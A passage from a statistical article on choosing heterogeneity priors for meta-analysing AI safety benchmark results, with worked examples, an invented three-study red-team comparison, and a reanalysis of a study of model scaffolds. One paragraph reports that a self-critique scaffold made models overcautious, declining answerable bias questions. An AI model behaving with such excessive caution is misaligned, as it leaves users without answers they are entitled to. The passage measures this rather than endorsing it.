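| 2 | 1.35 | 3.92 | 2.8 | 480 | 0.3–95% |

An evaluator who adopts a half-normal(0.5) prior claims that the odds of failure on two benchmarks will rarely differ by more than a factor of five. With a half-normal(1) prior, the factor is 22.

τ can also be translated into a sample size. Röver and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a single observation by τ and square the result. This gives the number of observations in a new study that would be as informative as infinitely many other studies of unlimited size. For a rate near 20%, a single prompt has a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Infinitely many other benchmarks of unlimited size would then be as informative about a new benchmark as 55 of its own prompts if τ is 0.34, or 14 if τ is 0.67.

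Software defaults need the same scrutiny. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI systems grade short answers, used the default prior in the statistics package brms, a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 2.5. As a prior for τ on the log-odds scale, this would have a median of 1.9 and a 95% quantile of 8, making it wider than any prior in the table.

### Medical contrasts and absolute rates

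The case for the half-normal(0.5) prior comes from medicine, where the usual outcome is a log odds ratio between treated and untreated patients. Röver and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that calls a τ between 0.1 and 0.5 "reasonable" for such outcomes, one between 0.5 and 1 "fairly high" and anything larger "fairly extreme". A half-normal(0.5) prior gives a 5% probability that τ exceeds 1, compared with 32% for a half-normal(1) prior. Other analysts have used scales as small as 0.18 or 0.32, reasoning that a treatment's relative effect should seldom be as low as half its average or as high as double. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) still uses half-normal(0.5) to analyze cancer trials.

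All of these numbers describe contrasts, which usually vary less than absolute rates. A model in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It splits the log-odds of an AI agent's success on a test into several parts. One part, with variance σ_B², is the benchmark's difficulty, which affects all models alike. Another, with variance σ_BM², is how much better or worse a particular model does on a particular benchmark. If we ignore the parts for the software around the model, one model's absolute results have heterogeneity τ² = σ_B² + σ_BM². In a contrast between two models the difficulty cancels, leaving τ² = 2σ_BM². If σ_B were 1 and σ_BM were 0.3, τ would be 1.04 for absolute rates and 0.42 for contrasts. A half-normal(0.5) prior would suit the contrasts, but the τ for absolute rates would fall far out in its tail.

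Röver and colleagues make this distinction in an example that pools placebo remission rates from four trials of a bowel disease. They chose a half-normal(1) prior because trial designers aim for a reliable comparison between groups, not for similar placebo rates across trials. The observed rates ranged only from 6% to 15%, and the heterogeneity was smaller than expected under the prior. Even so, the predicted rate for a new trial ranged from 3% to 34%.

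If true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation τ on the log-odds scale would be π/√3, or 1.81. A half-normal(0.5) prior gives a 0.03% probability that τ is above 1.81, and a half-normal(1) prior gives 7%. It makes sense to regard such values as extreme for four trials of the same disease with the same outcome, but they are not far-fetched for safety benchmarks, which may measure quite different behaviours.

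### Three results for Claude Opus 4.6

Gringras (2026) tested six models on several safety benchmarks, with and without software around them, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Three results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without that software show the problem. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids false answers to factual questions, and the sycophancy items test whether it resists agreeing with a user's stated opinion. The rates are shares of safe answers, so higher is better. Counting unsafe answers instead would reverse the signs of the log-odds and leave τ unchanged.

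| Benchmark | Safe answers | Items | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 96.3% | 300 | 3.27 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 98.3% | 300 | 4.08 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy resistance | 49.0% | 500 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

The three log-odds have a standard deviation of 2.2, larger than if rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Sampling noise explains very little of this variation, and the likelihood peaks at a τ of 2.2. Under a half-normal(0.5) prior, the probability of a τ at least that large is about one in 90,000.

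The next table shows the posterior for τ under five priors, with no prior information about μ. The first four are the priors compared earlier, which all have a median of 0.34.

| Prior | Most probable τ | Posterior median | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.5) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9–3.2 |
| Exponential | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.9 |
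| Half-Cauchy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0–6.7 |
| Half-normal(1) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9–2.8 |

With the half-normal(0.5) prior, the most probable τ is half the value best supported by the results alone, and the credible interval excludes that value. A reader could not detect this problem from the output. The interval is the narrowest in the table, but it covers values of τ that are unlikely under the prior and fit the results poorly.

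Statisticians call this prior–data conflict. An evaluator can check for it by calculating how often the prior would generate results at least as scattered as those observed. For the three Opus results, the probability is about 0.3% under half-normal(0.5), 5% under half-normal(1) and 9% under the half-Cauchy prior.

The benchmarks disagree widely on both the log-odds scale and the untransformed scale, so the conflict is not just an artefact of log-odds. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 100%, so the step from 96.3% to 98.3% is as large as the step from 49% to 68%, and the TruthfulQA figure depends on only five wrong answers. But the untransformed rates also have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, close to the 29 points of an even spread between 0% and 100%. The disagreement is mostly between sycophancy and the other two benchmarks.

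### The case for heavier tails

The half-normal prior has so much influence here because of its light tail. Moving from τ = 1.1 to τ = 2.2 makes the three Opus results about four times as likely, but it lowers the half-normal(0.5) density by a factor of about 1,400. It lowers the half-Cauchy density by a factor of less than four. Three benchmarks cannot overcome the half-normal prior because its influence grows with τ's distance from zero, whereas a heavy-tailed prior loses influence when the results clearly contradict it.

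The four priors with a median of 0.34 gave posterior medians from 1.2 to 2.0 for Opus, so the shape of the prior matters here even when its median is fixed. Röver and colleagues, by contrast, found in their sensitivity analyses that the shape mattered little. Their finding should hold when the results are compatible with the bulk of the prior, as they largely were in the medical examples.

Heavy tails make the prior more robust but also less able to exclude unreasonable values, as Röver and colleagues acknowledge. The half-Cauchy interval for Opus extends to a τ of 6.7. With that τ and a pooled mean of 50%, two-thirds of all benchmarks would have rates below 5% or above 95%. The analysis of Gelman's three coaching experiments needed a prior precisely to exclude such large values of τ.

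One compromise is to mix two priors, for example with 90% of the weight on half-normal(0.5) and 10% on half-normal(2). The Opus results are about 22 times as probable under the wide component as under the narrow one, so the wide component's weight rises from 10% to about 70%. If the three results had agreed, most of the weight would have stayed on the narrow component. A half-t prior with a few degrees of freedom works similarly because it is a mixture of half-normal priors with different scales.

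If an evaluator discovers a conflict with the prior after the analysis, Gelman would have them revise the prior. He regards any weakly informative prior as provisional, because a posterior that makes no sense means the analyst had knowledge that the prior left out. Röver and colleagues worry more about analysts who adjust a prior until they like the answer, and recommend fixing it in advance. Their concern seems more important for a safety report, because a developer may have an interest in a narrow interval. A heavy-tailed or mixture prior fixed in advance largely avoids the dilemma, since it already allows for the possibility that the analyst who chose it was wrong.

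A conflict can also mean that the results do not belong in one pool. Gringras treats the individual benchmark results as primary because each benchmark defines safety differently. He describes the pooled figure as a summary index rather than a measure of one underlying property. No heterogeneity prior can settle whether the results should be pooled.

### Priors from past meta-analyses

An analyst can base the prior for τ on how much past studies have differed, rather than on a judgment of which values are plausible. Turner and colleagues did this for log odds ratios in the Cochrane Database and, as Röver and colleagues report, arrived at a log-normal prior with a median of 0.28 and a 95% quantile of 1.16, roughly in line with half-normal(0.5).

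Simply collecting published estimates of τ does not work, because so many of them are zero. Another analysis of Cochrane data, by Günhan and colleagues, found a median estimate of 0.00, although its 95% quantile was 1.05. In their 2022 work, Röver and colleagues therefore go back to the individual study results and fit all the past meta-analyses together. Meta-analysis j has its own mean μ_j and heterogeneity τ_j, and the model adds a further level:

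τ_j ~ half-normal(s), s ~ uniform(0, b)

The bound b is large, for example 10 for log odds ratios. The prior is the fitted model's predictive distribution for the τ of a future meta-analysis. It has a somewhat heavier tail than a single half-normal distribution because it includes the uncertainty about s.

Röver and colleagues applied the method to 40 meta-analyses, covering 131 studies in total, from the German institute that assesses medical treatments. The predicted τ had a median of 0.14 and a 95% quantile of 0.46. Both are at most half the corresponding Cochrane figures, so the choice of past studies matters even within medicine. They leave open how to choose a representative collection.

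*Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis in Medicine* (2021) tested such priors more directly, using standardised differences between group means instead of odds ratios. It derived several priors from half of the Cochrane database and compared how well they predicted the other half. In models that allowed for both a treatment effect and heterogeneity, the priors performed about equally well. That is reassuring for choosing among reasonable medical priors, but the test data came from the same database as the priors.

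A conclusion can depend on the choice of prior even when the prior is derived from past data. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) examines whether a heart-failure treatment works differently in women and men. With six studies, the credible interval excluded "no difference" under every half-normal prior tried, with scales from 0.07 to 1.0. With only the four largest and most recent studies, the interval excluded "no difference" only when the scale was 0.1 or less.

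### Borrowing from medicine for AI

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the Cochrane Database, so some analysts borrow from other fields. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. A later reanalysis estimated what repeated trials of the same kind might find. A single trial contains no information about τ, so τ had to come entirely from the prior. The reanalysis used typical values of τ from medical trials in the Cochrane Database (about 0.22) and from a small set of economic trials (about 0.31).

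With the medical data, the 95% prediction interval for a new trial ran from 0.5 to 2.4 times the usual completion time. It was 0.42 to 2.8 times with the economic data and 0.13 to 9.6 times with a deliberately broad prior. The probability that AI tools slow developers down on average was 77%, 72% and 66% respectively. The choice among the three therefore affected the range for a new trial much more than the direction of the result.

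Such spreads may not apply to safety benchmarks. Reviewers select trials for a medical meta-analysis that test similar treatments on similar patients with similar outcomes, whereas two safety benchmarks may have little in common beyond the word "safety". The variation among drug trials gives no reason to expect a model's resistance to flattery to resemble its resistance to stereotypes.

Every prior makes a claim about τ, including the supposedly neutral ones. The brms default puts more than half of its probability on values that Röver and colleagues would call extreme even for absolute rates. A borrowed prior at least has a stated origin that others can criticise. An analyst can also compare several sources, as the METR reanalysis did, or express doubt about a source by mixing its prior with a wider one.

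This reply is somewhat persuasive for contrasts. METR's result is a contrast between working with and without AI, and the medical and economic results that the reanalysis borrowed from are also contrasts. So is a comparison of two models on the same benchmarks, and a medical prior with a widened tail is a defensible starting point for it. The reply fails for absolute rates, because the borrowed numbers come from contrasts and the Opus results show that absolute rates can vary much more.

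Geneticists face a similar shortage of past meta-analyses. For effects that only a few studies have measured, *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) proposes learning a plausible τ from the many analogous relationships elsewhere in the genome. The closest equivalent for an evaluator is the spread of other models' results across the same benchmarks. That spread includes differences in benchmark difficulty, which medical contrasts leave out.

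## How much does the prior matter when the results agree?

With three studies, the choice between two standard priors can decide whether an evaluator may call a new model safer than the old one, even when the results agree and the prior would seem to matter little. This can happen even with contrasts between two models, which are the best case for a prior borrowed from medicine.

### Three studies that agree

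In an invented example, three red-team studies each compare a newer model with an older one from the same family. The log odds ratios of an unsafe response for the newer model relative to the older are −0.65, −0.50 and −0.35, each with a standard error of 0.20. Negative values favour the newer model, and the average of −0.50 means its odds of an unsafe response are about 39% lower. The three estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15, so they vary slightly less than we would expect from sampling noise alone.

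If τ were known and there were no prior information about μ, the posterior for μ would be normal, with mean −0.50 and variance (0.04 + τ²)/3. Its 95% interval extends 0.23 either side of the mean at τ = 0 and reaches zero when τ is 0.39. The conclusion that the newer model is safer on average therefore depends mainly on how probable it is that τ exceeds about 0.4.

The likelihood of τ derived earlier becomes exp(−0.0225/v)/v, with v = 0.04 + τ². Multiplying it by a prior and rescaling gives the posterior. The table shows the posterior probability in each range of τ under two half-normal priors. It also shows the likelihood relative to its value at τ = 0 and the half-width for μ, both calculated at the middle of each range.

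| τ | Likelihood | 95% half-width for μ | Half-normal(0.5): prior → posterior | Half-normal(1): prior → posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 31% → 58% | 16% → 50% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 27% → 27% | 15% → 26% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 19% → 10% | 14% → 12% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 12% → 3% | 12% → 6% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 6% → 1% | 11% → 3% |
| above 1.0 | below 0.07 | above 1.15 | 5% → 0.5% | 32% → 4% |

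The posterior for μ is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each value of τ, weighted by the posterior for τ. With the half-normal(0.5) prior and the coarse ranges above, it is roughly

0.58·N(−0.50, 0.13²) + 0.27·N(−0.50, 0.21²) + 0.10·N(−0.50, 0.31²) + 0.03·N(−0.50, 0.42²)

plus a remainder of about 0.02 with standard deviations above 0.5. About 95% of this mixture lies within 0.41 of −0.50, and a much finer grid gives the same half-width.

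### One set of results, two verdicts

The next table compares methods on the same three results. All intervals are centred on −0.50. The last column gives the posterior probability that μ is below zero, which the two Hartung–Knapp methods do not provide.

| Method | 95% half-width | 95% interval for μ | Probability that the newer model is safer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 0.23 | −0.73 to −0.27 | above 99.9% |
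| Hartung–Knapp | 0.37 | −0.87 to −0.13 | – |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp | 0.50 | −0.997 to −0.003 | – |
| Half-normal(0.25) | 0.31 | −0.81 to −0.19 | 99.7% |
| Half-normal(0.5) | 0.41 | −0.91 to −0.09 | 98.6% |
| Half-Cauchy(0.5) | 0.43 | −0.93 to −0.07 | 98.3% |
| Half-normal(1) | 0.55 | −1.05 to 0.05 | 97.0% |
| Improper uniform | about 1.5 | −2.0 to 1.0 | 92% |

The claim that the newer model is safer on average holds under the half-normal(0.5) prior but not under the half-normal(1) prior. Both priors fit published advice. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) calls half-normal and half-Cauchy priors with scale 0.5 reasonable for log odds ratios, and suggests a larger scale or a heavier tail as a more conservative check. If an analyst started from half-normal(0.5), the claim would fail a check that doubled the scale but pass one that used the heavier-tailed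 half-Cauchy(0.5).

The two Hartung–Knapp intervals also differ considerably. The correction factor q is only 0.56 here because the results agree closely, and the modified method replaces it with 1. In the 2015 simulations by Röver and colleagues, q also fell below 1 in 61% of cases on average with the usual moment estimate of τ. The modified interval for the three studies excludes zero by only 0.003, so classical methods do not give a secure conclusion either.

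The probability that the newer model is safer on average falls only from 98.6% to 97.0%, but the verdict changes because the 95% interval includes zero once that probability drops below 97.5%. A report that gave the probability itself would show a modest loss of confidence. The improper uniform prior lowers the probability further, but only to 92%.

The prediction for a further study is less favourable. Under the half-normal(0.5) prior, the study's true log odds ratio would be −0.50 ± 0.74, an interval that includes zero, and the probability that it favours the newer model is about 94%. Under the half-normal(1) prior, the half-width is 1.05 and the probability is 92%. Neither prior therefore gives the usual 95% support for claiming that the newer model would also do better on the next test of this kind.

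### Why agreement leaves the width open

The likelihoods in the first table show that three agreeing results are strong evidence against very large values of τ but weak evidence against moderate ones.

The half-normal(0.5) and half-normal(1) priors have medians for τ of 0.34 and 0.67, but their posterior medians are 0.16 and 0.20, so the results remove most of the disagreement about typical values. The posterior 95% quantiles remain further apart, at 0.60 and 0.93, and large values of τ matter most for the interval. Under the half-normal(0.5) prior, values above 0.4 have only 15% of the posterior probability but account for 84% of the probability that the newer model is no safer on average. Under the half-normal(1) prior, they have 25% of the posterior probability.

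The half-Cauchy(0.5) prior widens the interval only from 0.41 to 0.43. Its very heavy tail puts much more probability on extreme values of τ, but the likelihood is low there when the results agree, so the prior's density between about 0.4 and 1 matters more. The half-Cauchy density falls quickly at first. At τ = 0.5 it is 50% of its value at zero, compared with 61% for half-normal(0.5) and 88% for half-normal(1).

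A fourth study that also gave −0.50 with a standard error of 0.20 would reduce the half-width under half-normal(1) from 0.55 to 0.33 and raise the probability that the newer model is safer on average to 99.2%. Using four times as many prompts in each of the original studies would halve their standard errors, but if the three results stayed the same, the half-width would fall only to about 0.50, and the interval would still reach almost exactly to zero.

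### When the prior also moves the centre

With equal standard errors, every value of τ gives the three studies equal weight, so no prior on τ can move the estimate from −0.50. The prior can matter when the standard errors differ. If the study at −0.65 had a standard error of 0.30 and the study at −0.35 had one of 0.10, the common-effect estimate would be −0.40, close to the most precise study's result. As τ grew, the estimate would approach the plain average of −0.50. The posterior mean would be −0.445 under a half-normal(0.5) prior and −0.452 under a half-normal(1) prior. Allowing for heterogeneity therefore moves the estimate by about 0.05, while switching between these two priors moves it by only 0.007.

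Röver and colleagues report both effects in two real meta-analyses of four trials each. The first meta-analysis estimates how many days exercise shortens a respiratory infection by, and the second estimates how an iron treatment changes the rate of hospitalisation or death in heart-failure patients. Negative values favour the treatment in both.

| Prior on τ | Exercise: difference in days | Iron treatment: log rate ratio |
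|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.25) | −1.11 (−1.73 to −0.53) | −0.50 (−1.01 to 0.01) |
| Half-normal(0.5) | −1.16 (−2.03 to −0.44) | −0.49 (−1.10 to 0.15) |
| Half-normal(1) | −1.22 (−2.45 to −0.31) | −0.48 (−1.24 to 0.35) |
| Jeffreys | −1.27 (−3.03 to −0.05) | −0.47 (−1.39 to 0.55) |
| Improper uniform | −1.30 (−3.98 to 0.58) | −0.47 (−1.68 to 0.91) |

In the exercise trials, the largest effect, −3.40 days, comes from the least precise study. A prior that favours larger τ gives that study more weight, which moves the estimate away from zero and extends the interval mostly in that direction. The conclusion that exercise helps holds under every half-normal prior in the table. In the heart-failure trials, the estimate hardly moves, and the interval includes zero under every prior, though barely so with half-normal(0.25).

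### Measuring the prior's influence

The simplest check is to plot the prior and posterior of τ on the same axes. If the two curves nearly coincide, the results have added little information about τ. Röver and colleagues found this for the exercise trials, where the half-normal(0.5) prior has a median of 0.34 and a 95% quantile of 0.98, and the posterior has a median of 0.29 and a credible interval from 0 to 0.87. The curves differ more in the invented example, but the upper tail is worth checking as well as the median because it largely determines the width of the interval for μ.

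Hunanyan, Rue and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of empirical determinacy*, measure pooling by the average of τ²/(τ² + σ_i²) over the studies, which is 0 for complete pooling and 1 for none. For the three studies, this average is 0.74 at the median of the half-normal(0.5) prior and 0.92 at the median of the half-normal(1) prior. At the corresponding posterior medians, it is about 0.4 and 0.5. Both priors imply fairly little pooling, and the results increase it in both analyses.

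They also measure how strongly the data determine each posterior. They raise the likelihood to a power w close to 1, which imitates having slightly more or less data, and record how quickly the posterior changes. They then split that change into a shift in location and a change in spread. In the three-study example, w changes all the standard errors by the same factor, so the posterior for μ keeps the same centre and only its spread changes.

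A second approach is to repeat the analysis with priors ordered from smaller to larger τ. Röver and colleagues recommend this because larger values of τ generally make the analysis more cautious, and the posteriors generally follow the same order as the priors. The comparison is cleaner when only the scale varies within one family. Posteriors from half-normal priors keep the order as the scale increases, but posteriors from different families of priors may not. For example, the half-Cauchy(0.5) prior has less probability below τ = 0.2 than the half-normal(0.5) prior (24% against 31%), but its posterior has slightly more (60% against 58%).

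An analyst can also find the scale at which the conclusion changes. For the three studies, the 95% interval for μ first reaches zero at a half-normal scale of about 0.8. Reporting that scale is more informative than listing priors that all happened to agree. Readers can interpret it in terms of differences between studies, since a half-normal(0.8) prior has a median τ of 0.54 and leaves a 5% probability that τ exceeds about 1.6. A reader can accept the claim that the newer model is safer on average if they think this prior allows too much heterogeneity, and should reject it if they think the prior allows too little.

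Medical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, carried one out on a simulated lymphoma trial that supplemented its 140 control patients with 100 from an outside source. In their model, τ governs how far the two control groups may differ. They lowered its half-normal scale from 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and the 95% interval for the treatment's hazard ratio first fell entirely below 1 at a scale of 0.25. Refitting the model for all 91 scales took 202 minutes, while reweighting the draws from a single fit took one minute and gave a tipping point of 0.26. For three benchmarks and a normal model, refitting at every scale takes only seconds, but reweighting could help with larger models of individual prompts.

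*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes the general idea of working back from a posterior to the prior that would produce it. An evaluator can also search for changes to the data that would alter the conclusion. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) shifts all the borrowed outside data by the same amount to find the smallest shift that changes whether a 95% interval excludes zero. In the three-study example, adding 0.09 to every result would change the conclusion under half-normal(0.5), and subtracting 0.05 would change it under half-normal(1). Both shifts are less than half of one study's standard error.

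Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer an automated check that raises the prior to a power α. Values below 1 weaken the prior and values above 1 strengthen it. In a model with several levels, they advise scaling only the top-level priors, which here means the prior on τ and not the distribution of true results around μ. This turns a half-normal prior with scale s into one with scale s/√α, so moving from scale 0.5 to scale 1 corresponds to α = 0.25. The verdict changes at an α of about 0.4, so a check that stopped at α = 0.5, where the scale is 0.71, would miss this change. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that a check without warnings does not prove a model insensitive to other changes, and they advise against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

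*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that companies document how much a prior influences a result and plan sensitivity analyses with a range of reasonable alternatives. It also suggests comparing an informative prior with a minimally informative one. For the three studies, changing only the prior, from half-normal(0.5) to improper uniform, makes the interval nearly four times as wide.

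### Information, or a lack of evidence?

One response to the change of verdict is that the verdict should depend on the prior, because three studies cannot show how much such contrasts vary and the analyst has to get that information from elsewhere. Röver and colleagues argue that sensitivity to the prior is a concern only if the prior lacks a convincing justification. On this view, an analyst who chose half-normal(0.5) for good reasons should accept the resulting posterior even when the results have added little to it.

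Using no prior information has odd consequences. Under the improper uniform prior, three studies that agreed this well could establish an improvement only if the odds of an unsafe response fell by almost 80%. In the exercise example, the same prior gives a credible interval for τ that extends to 4.6 days. Few people would defend a value that large, since the infections last about a week.

Röver and colleagues also warn that routinely listing alternative analyses encourages people to switch between conclusions. They prefer to express uncertainty about the scale in a single mixture prior. If the evaluator gives half-normal(0.5) and half-normal(1) equal weight, the three results shift the weights to 63% and 37%, because agreement is more probable under the narrower prior. The interval then has a half-width of 0.46 and excludes zero, and the probability that the newer model is safer on average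 is 98.0%. However, the verdict now depends partly on the choice of equal starting weights.

The opposite response is that the studies do not supply enough evidence for the claim. If two informed analysts can reach different verdicts from the same results only because one allows for somewhat more heterogeneity, the verdict comes from their assumptions. Röver and colleagues accept that analysts with different prior beliefs may draw different conclusions from the same data. A reader who shares neither analyst's beliefs therefore has a reason to treat the question as open.

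The right response depends on the support for a scale below about 0.8. Medicine has that support. Friede and colleagues consider half-normal(0.5) a sensible choice in many applications because it covers the heterogeneity that meta-analyses typically find. For the heart-failure trials, Röver and colleagues say that one could even argue for half-normal(0.25), since the same sponsor ran all four trials to similar protocols. An evaluator might make a similar argument about three red-team studies from one laboratory, though μ would then describe only the kind of study that laboratory runs.

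Without such an argument, the second response seems more persuasive for AI safety. Nobody has yet collected enough comparisons of successive models to establish how much the difference between them varies across red-team studies. An evaluator with enough earlier comparisons could estimate this variation with the method that Röver and colleagues applied to past medical meta-analyses, and might find that a half-normal(0.5) prior allows for too much of it. Until then, the three studies support a probability of roughly 97–99% that the newer model is safer on average, and a release decision should not depend on where in that range the chosen prior puts it.

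## How much does the prior matter when the results disagree?

In the three-study example, the results agreed, but the choice of prior still decided the verdict. When results disagree strongly, the prior can change the width of the interval for μ even more, yet every reasonable prior may lead to the same verdict. Gringras's 2026 study of scaffolds is a real example. A scaffold is software that manages a model's calls, for instance by having the model use tools or review its own answers.

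### The scaffolding study

Developers usually test the safety of a bare model and then build it into a larger system. Gringras tested whether the safety scores still hold in the larger system by running every combination of six models, four benchmarks and four configurations. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks were BBQ (800 items), TruthfulQA (817) and the sycophancy items (500). The fourth combined 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that look unsafe.

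In direct use, the model receives a question and answers it. The ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model critiques the answer's safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls, and combines the answers in a final call.

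Gringras registered the hypotheses, statistical model and scoring rules before collecting data, and published a list of later changes. These included adding Mistral Large 2 and replacing the main regression method. Exclusions left 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. Most of the excluded responses were Gemini's 2,000 answers to the sycophancy items, which had come from an older Gemini model by mistake, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

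Across all the pooled data, the share of safe responses was 75.9% in direct use and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. The difference was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to −0.2. Gringras had also registered an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within a margin the analyst considers too small to matter, here ±2 points. The 90% interval ran from −1.37 to −0.28, so the multi-agent scaffold counted as equivalent to direct use.

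### Four contrasts behind one average

Gringras also reports the contrast on each benchmark. The standard errors below come from dividing the width of each 90% interval by 3.29.

| Benchmark | Multi-agent minus direct (points) | 90% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −7.55 | −8.58 to −6.48 | 0.64 |
| Sycophancy resistance | +2.06 | 0.85 to 3.31 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.13 | 3.20 to 5.12 | 0.58 |
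| XSTest/OR-Bench | −0.48 | −1.24 to 0.28 | 0.46 |

Only XSTest/OR-Bench passes the equivalence test on its own. The large loss on BBQ and the gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel in the pooled figure.

Much of the measured safety loss on BBQ looks like excessive caution. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while others supply it. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the unanswerable questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones.

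### Pooling the four contrasts

We can estimate how the multi-agent scaffold affects safety benchmarks in general by treating the four contrasts as a sample from a wider population and applying the random-effects model. We use percentage points because the equivalence margin does. The standard errors are all near 0.6, so we can treat them as equal. The plain average of the contrasts is −0.46 and their standard deviation is 5.1, more than eight times the typical standard error.

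The table shows the results of applying different methods to these four numbers. The t interval uses three degrees of freedom and matches the Hartung–Knapp interval when standard errors are equal.

| Method | 95% half-width for μ | 95% interval for μ | Probability that μ is within ±2 | Probability that a new benchmark's true contrast is outside ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 0.6 | −1.0 to 0.1 | above 99.9% | – |
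| Half-normal(2) | 4.0 | −4.4 to 3.5 | 69% | 63% |
| Half-normal(5) | 6.0 | −6.5 to 5.5 | 55% | 72% |
| t interval | 8.1 | −8.6 to 7.6 | – | – |
| Improper uniform | 13.4 | −13.8 to 12.9 | 41% | 80% |

Among the methods that allow for heterogeneity, the widest interval is more than three times as wide as the narrowest. None of these methods comes close to establishing equivalence. Even under the half-normal(2) prior, the average effect has a 31% chance of lying outside the margin.

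The verdict is stable because strong disagreement rules out small values of τ. With four benchmarks and negligible sampling error, the lower limit of the 95% interval for τ is 0.57 times the observed standard deviation, or 2.9 points here. Even if τ were only 2.9, the half-width for μ would be 2.9 points, which is more than the margin. The priors differ mainly in how much larger they allow τ to be, and larger values only make equivalence harder to show. In the three-study example, small values of τ remained plausible, so the verdict depended on the prior.

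An analyst could still conclude equivalence by assuming that τ is zero or close to it. The common-effect model, which assumes τ is zero, gives an interval well inside the margin, but the weighted scatter Q is about 197, whereas sampling noise alone would give about 3. A half-normal prior on τ would need a scale as small as about 0.4 points for the 90% interval for μ to fit inside ±2. That prior gives only a 5% probability that τ exceeds 0.8 points, even though the four contrasts range from −7.6 to +4.1.

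The half-normal(2) prior is hard to defend after seeing the results, because it would generate contrasts at least this scattered only about 2.5% of the time, compared with 26% for half-normal(5). At a safe rate of 75%, scales of 2 and 5 points correspond to about 0.11 and 0.27 in log-odds, so both priors are tighter than the half-normal(0.5) prior common in medicine. The choice between them matters when quoting a range for μ, and the wider range from half-normal(5) seems better.

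Testing on more benchmarks would help only slowly. If the standard deviation across benchmarks stayed near 5 points and the average stayed at −0.5, an evaluator would need about 30 benchmarks before the 90% interval for μ fit inside the margin. Even then, the scaffold would change the score by more than 2 points on most individual benchmarks.

### What the published interval covers

The published interval of −1.5 to −0.2 can still be right, because it concerns the average over a fixed mix of items from these four benchmarks. We can reproduce that average without τ by weighting the four contrasts by each benchmark's share of the responses, which gives −0.8. The shares are about 32% each for BBQ and TruthfulQA, 20% for XSTest/OR-Bench and 16% for sycophancy.

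For the uncertainty, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the variance of a weighted average over fixed tasks. If the sampling errors are independent, it is

Σ w_j²σ_j²

where w_j is the weight of benchmark j. The standard error is then 0.32 and the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to −0.2, almost exactly as published. Gringras obtained the published interval by resampling test items 2,000 times, always from the same four benchmarks and with the same six models. It therefore includes the uncertainty from having a limited number of items, but none from having only four benchmarks.

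NIST lets the evaluator choose whether to treat the benchmarks as a fixed set or as a sample from a wider population, but the evaluator should state the choice. A developer whose internal policy names exactly these four benchmarks, in these proportions, could reasonably use the published interval. A regulator who wants to know whether adding a critic is harmless in general needs μ or the prediction for a new benchmark. Gringras treats the pooled figure only as a summary index.

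Even for a fixed mix, the answer depends heavily on the weights. The item-weighted average of the remaining three contrasts would be +2.3 points without BBQ and −3.2 without TruthfulQA. Both are outside the equivalence margin, on opposite sides. Gringras repeated the analysis under 18 combinations of choices, some of which left out sycophancy or XSTest/OR-Bench, but none left out BBQ or TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks that move the average most.

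An evaluator can also ask how much weight one benchmark would need to change the verdict. If BBQ received more than 41% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the average would fall below −2. Longjohn and colleagues recommend examining a range of weights. In a set of image tasks, they found that a model with a poor overall rank could rank first when certain tasks counted for more.

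A fixed mix does not need a prior on τ, but adding one can still change the result. Longjohn and colleagues simulate two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The models tie on the two large tasks, but on the small one model A answers 100 questions correctly and model B answers 115. Resampling the questions gives an interval for A minus B from −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. A hierarchical model with a strong prior gives a narrower interval, from −2.1 to −0.3, which correctly identifies B as better. However, the prior carries as much weight as 4,000 questions per task, and its expected accuracy is 52.5% for B and 50% for A, so it favors B even on the two tasks where the models tied.

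### The same problem for bad news

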